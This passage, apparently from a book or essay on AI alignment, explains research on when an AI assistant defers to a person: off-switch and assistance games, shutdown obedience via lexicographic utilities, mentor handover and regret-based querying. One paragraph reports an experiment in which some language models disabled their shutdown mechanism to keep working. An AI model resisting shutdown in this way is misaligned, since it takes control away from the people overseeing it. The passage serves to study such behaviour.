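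The person may also be wrong about the facts. A dam operator might refuse to open a gate because she expects the rain to stop, even though the system has a better forecast. Garber and coauthors argue that such differences in belief undermine the guarantees for assistance games. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge this argument and leave the problem to future work.

### Learning from preferences before deciding

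*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) restates the problem as a game in which chance first determines the person's utility function. Benavoli and colleagues object that its irrational person minimises her own utility, which real people don't do, and that its robot never learns from her preferences. They use a signalling game instead, in which one player has private information and sends a message to the other:

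1. Chance determines the person's utility function and the random errors in her judgments.
2. She sends the robot a set of comparisons between options.
3. The robot uses them to form a posterior over her utility function. The posterior is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over whole functions.
4. The robot takes a new action x, keeps to the status quo o, or proposes x and defers.
5. If the robot defers, she chooses between x and o, again with some error.

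In the retail example, o might be the immediate refund that the clerk was about to give and x a different response that the robot has found. The robot maximises the clerk's expected utility. Whether it should defer depends on its own uncertainty and on the clerk's errors:

| | Robot has a point estimate | Robot has a posterior with some spread |
|---|---|---|
| Person never errs | Deferring ties with the better alternative | Deferring is best |
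| Person sometimes errs | Deferring is never best | It depends on the size of the errors and of the uncertainty |

A robot has a point estimate when it treats one utility function as certain. Suppose it estimates that x is worth 1 and o is worth 0, and expects the clerk to choose x 76% of the time. It then values deferring at 0.76 × 1 + 0.24 × 0 = 0.76, which is less than the 1 it expects from acting. The same holds for any two different values, because any chance that the clerk chooses the worse option lowers the average. The robot can only interpret the clerk's choice of o as a mistake. It can't account for the possibility that its own estimate is badly wrong.

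If messages carry any penalty, a robot with a point estimate never defers, even to someone who never makes mistakes. Benavoli and colleagues advise people who value their supervisory role not to penalise messages. This helps only when the penalty is optional, because answering questions takes time whether or not the robot's designers count it.

They also prove that an honest message is best for the person, since the robot is working for her. But if she knows in advance that her own errors will lead her to choose badly, she could do better by misleading the robot. Benavoli and colleagues expect this not to help her over repeated interactions.

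A robot that defers still has to decide what to propose. Benavoli and colleagues compare three strategies. The "natural" strategy proposes the option with the largest expected improvement, counting a refusal as no change. The "corporate" strategy proposes whatever the person is most likely to accept. Suppose option A has a 90% chance of being worth 1 more than the status quo, option B has a 50% chance of being worth 10 more, and each is otherwise worse than the status quo. The natural strategy proposes B, and the corporate strategy proposes A. The corporate strategy tends to produce many small improvements and many messages, which suits a company that charges by use. The "collaborative" strategy aims for improvements large enough for an error-prone person to recognise.

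Benavoli and colleagues tested the theory in 1,000 simulated runs. In each, they drew a utility function at random, generated 30 noisy preferences from it and let a robot choose between acting, keeping the status quo and deferring. They compared four ways of computing the posterior. One kept only the most probable function, as a standard neural network does. Two others, the Laplace approximation and expectation propagation, approximated the posterior with a Gaussian. The fourth drew samples from the exact posterior.

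The robot with the single function never deferred, which the arithmetic of mixtures guarantees. The other three made fairly similar decisions, and the robot that used the exact posterior came closest to the best ones. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that an approximate posterior is better than none. The simulated people made exactly the kind of errors that the robots assumed, so the test does not show how well the method handles real people's errors.

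### People who look noisy but are not

If developers make people choose between options they cannot rank, consistent people may look error-prone to the robot. Suppose a person has two utility functions and resolves conflicts by averaging them, with weight w on the first and 1 − w on the second. She intends to use the weight t, but the actual weight varies a little from one choice to the next. If d₁ and d₂ are the advantages of x over y under the two functions, Benavoli and colleagues show that she picks x with a probability of about

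Φ((t·d₁ + (1 − t)·d₂) / (τ·|d₁ − d₂|))

where τ is the standard deviation of the weight. This is almost the standard formula for a person who makes random errors, but here the apparent error is larger when the two functions disagree.

For example, suppose that t is 0.5 and τ is 0.1. If x is better by 3 under one function and worse by 2 under the other, she picks x whenever w is above 0.4, which is about 84% of the time. If x is better by 3 under one function and by 2 under the other, she always picks it. She makes no mistakes in either case, but in the first the robot sees her pick the other option about 16% of the time.

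A robot with a point estimate of the person's utility function would conclude that she makes errors and would never defer to her. Benavoli and colleagues therefore want to let people answer that two options are incomparable, so that the robot can learn several utility functions.

Benavoli and colleagues' final result about assistance games covers the case where the reward functions disagree. Each action has a value under every function, and the robot compares actions by dominance. If it defers, the person chooses x only if x dominates o, and otherwise keeps o. Benavoli and colleagues state that deferring to a person who never errs is never dominated, and that for a robot with a point estimate, deferring to an error-prone person is always dominated. They add that both results hold specifically when one action dominates the other. Otherwise the robot is undecided and, in their words, "no action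 is taken".

The dominance qualification excludes the cases in which the functions disagree, and both statements can fail in those cases. Suppose the gains from x under two functions are independent, each with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, and the person approves x only if both gains are positive. The first gain averages 1.396 if negative values are counted as zero, and the second is positive with probability 0.691. Deferring is therefore worth 1.396 × 0.691 ≈ 0.965 under the first function, and the same under the second. Acting is worth 1 under each, so it dominates deferring, even to somebody who never errs. She would refuse an action that gains 5 under one function and loses 0.1 under the other, and the gains forgone through such refusals outweigh the harm she prevents.

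The proof applies the single-function argument to each reward function separately. That would work if her choice always gave her the higher value under every function, but no choice does when the functions disagree.

The other statement fails too. Suppose a robot is certain that x is worth 3 under one reward function and −2 under the other, and that the status quo, o, is worth 0 under both. If an error-prone person would approve x half the time, deferring to her is worth 1.5 on average under the first function and −1 under the second. None of these three options dominates another, so dominance gives the robot no reason to seek or avoid her supervision.

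### Instructions to shut down

An order to shut down also calls for deference, but the robot doesn't have to work out what the person wants. Benavoli and colleagues require that the robot never block a shutdown the person has ordered or cause one she hasn't. They also require that its preferences about tasks be independent of its preferences about shutting down.

They prove that a single utility function can meet these conditions only if the value of shutting down depends on the instruction. If the training data leave out the instruction, the robot learns whichever answer was more common. It may then value staying on even when the person has told it to stop.

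A developer could instead give the robot a fixed bonus for obedience. If disobeying could gain the robot up to 5 on each task, a bonus of 10 would outweigh the gain from one task, but not the 15 it could gain from three. An infinite bonus would make all obedient plans equally good, so the robot could not choose between them. Benavoli and colleagues prefer lexicographic utilities, which avoid both problems by comparing plans on obedience first and using the tasks only to break ties.

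Strict priority works better for a clear order than for a broad moral rule. An absolute rule against killing anyone would prevent a robot from driving to fetch a coffee, because every drive carries some risk of a fatal accident.

Benavoli and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish as evidence that current training does not secure obedience. In simplified form, a language model works through three tasks and is warned during the first that it will be shut down when it starts the next. Models including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled the shutdown mechanism and carried on. Most models resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which usually takes precedence, than when it was in the user's message. The experiment tests obedience to a clear instruction, so an agent could pass it and still fail to ask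 when a user's preferences are unclear.

### Handing over to a mentor

In an assistance game, the person has to judge the robot's plan and may not recognise a dangerous one. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, note that she might still be trusted not to take such a dangerous action by accident herself. Their agent therefore lets a mentor choose the action instead of asking for approval of its plan.

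The agent has a posterior over world-models, which predict its observations and rewards. It takes the models in order of probability, starting with the most probable, until their total posterior probability exceeds β. It then finds the policy whose lowest expected reward across these models is highest. This is maximin over a credible set. The models all predict the same reward signal, so their expected rewards are on a common scale. However, the agent has to observe that signal, and Alice's assistant has no such signal.

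To decide whether to hand over, the agent follows these steps:

1. It draws one world-model and one model of the mentor's behaviour from its posteriors.
2. It calculates what the mentor would achieve if both were correct.
3. It hands over if this exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random positive amount. It also hands over if its own worst-case value is zero.

Rewards lie between 0 and 1. Suppose the mentor would achieve 0.7, the agent's worst-case value is 0.3 and the random amount is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2. The agent hands over to the mentor if the random amount is below 0.4, the gap between the two values. This happens with probability 20%.

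Cohen and Hutter prove that, in the long run, the agent does at least as well as the mentor and the probability that it hands control to the mentor falls to zero. The agent can also do better than the mentor. For example, if the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action worth 1 and an action worth ½, the agent learns to choose the better action more than half the time.

Their safety theorem concerns events that have never happened. For any such event E that is simple enough to compute, take a world-model that matches the true one until E occurs and then predicts zero reward forever. Until E happens, no evidence can tell the two models apart, so their relative probabilities never change. If β is high enough, the agent keeps the second model in its set. Any policy that causes E then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent chooses another or hands over. The probability that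 the agent never causes E for the first time is at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c · w)

where w is the prior probability of the true world-model and c is the prior probability of the second model divided by w. If w is 1% and c is one in a thousand, a 99% guarantee requires β to be at least 0.9999999.

Developers do not have to describe E in advance, which is useful if they cannot list every possible catastrophe. But the theorem applies equally to harmless and beneficial events, so a very pessimistic agent also avoids causing good things that have never happened before. The mentor limits this drawback, because the agent can learn from whatever the mentor does.

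The results assume that the true world-model is among those the agent considers. They apply to the long run and give no limit on how many times the agent defers before then. Cohen and Hutter's agent is an ideal for practical systems to approximate, and they present no practical algorithm for a powerful agent of this kind.

### Choosing which questions to ask

An agent that asks for information instead of deferring can pick the questions that matter most to its decision. In the flight example, the 2-dollar flight was the safest choice, but its largest regret was 29, which is too much if Alice can accept a loss of only 10.

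Suppose the assistant asks whether an hour matters more to her than a dollar. If she says no, the largest regret of the 2-dollar flight falls to 5. If she says yes, the 6-dollar flight has a largest regret of 6. Either way, one question is enough, though it does not make any flight dominate all the others. After a yes, only the 1-dollar flight is dominated, so an assistant that insisted on unanimity would have to keep asking.

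*Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* tests this approach on problems with 50 unknown rewards. A program that chose questions based on its current solution found a provably optimal policy in fewer than 100 questions on average. It had a nearly optimal policy after fewer than 50, and needed the rest to prove that the policy was good enough. Policies chosen by minimax regret also did much better under the true rewards than those chosen by maximin.

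The computer scientists Shun Zhang, Edmund Durfee and Satinder Singh apply the idea to side effects in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (2018). In one example, a person tells a robot to turn off a switch in a space with a carpet. The robot knows its task but may not know whether it may cross the carpet. It changes only the features of its surroundings that the person has explicitly permitted it to change, so it starts with the best plan that has no unapproved side effects. It can then ask whether certain side effects are acceptable, and it picks the query that minimises its largest possible regret. In a shorter paper, *On Querying for Safe Optimality in Factored Markov Decision Processes* (2018), they report that their method is faster than a more exhaustive search and finds better queries than the best known heuristic.

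Sometimes the robot has no plan that it knows to be safe. In *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh try to find one, or prove that none exists, by asking about as few side effects as possible. Suppose one route to the switch crosses the carpet and moves a box, and the only other route opens a door. If the robot asks about the door first, a single yes shows that the door route is safe, while the carpet route would need two. If the answer is no, a second no about either the carpet or the box proves that no safe route exists.

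These methods save Alice time, but they still depend on her having an answer. The robot must also have listed the right side effects, since it cannot ask about a feature missing from its model of the world.

### When the person cannot rank the options either

Questions can show the assistant which reward function describes Alice, but they cannot resolve a conflict between functions that all describe her. If r₁ and r₃ both describe her, she cannot rank B against doing nothing, even though she knows everything relevant about B. Asking her repeatedly to compare the two options will not produce a ranking, although she may answer differently each time.

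If the assistant insists on a yes or no, it may learn something false. Suppose Alice approves B today because she happens to give r₁ more weight. A learner that treats answers as strict constraints deletes r₃, and B then seems to dominate doing nothing. Letting her answer "I can't rank these" prevents that mistake. The assistant can also use the small-improvement test to check whether she finds the two options equally good.

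Recording Alice's indecision accurately does not settle which option to choose. Benavoli and colleagues mention research suggesting that people often choose in two stages, first discarding dominated options and then applying some secondary criterion, often with an element of chance. The assistant could discard the dominated options and let Alice choose from the rest. Her choice would authorise the assistant to act, but it would not be evidence that she would choose the same way next time.

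Separate questions can also lead her into the money pump described earlier, even if she answers each one sincerely. To avoid this, the assistant has to show her all the options together or remember what she has already given up.

If the functions belong to different people, asking Alice and Bob gives the assistant two clear rankings but not the weights to combine them.
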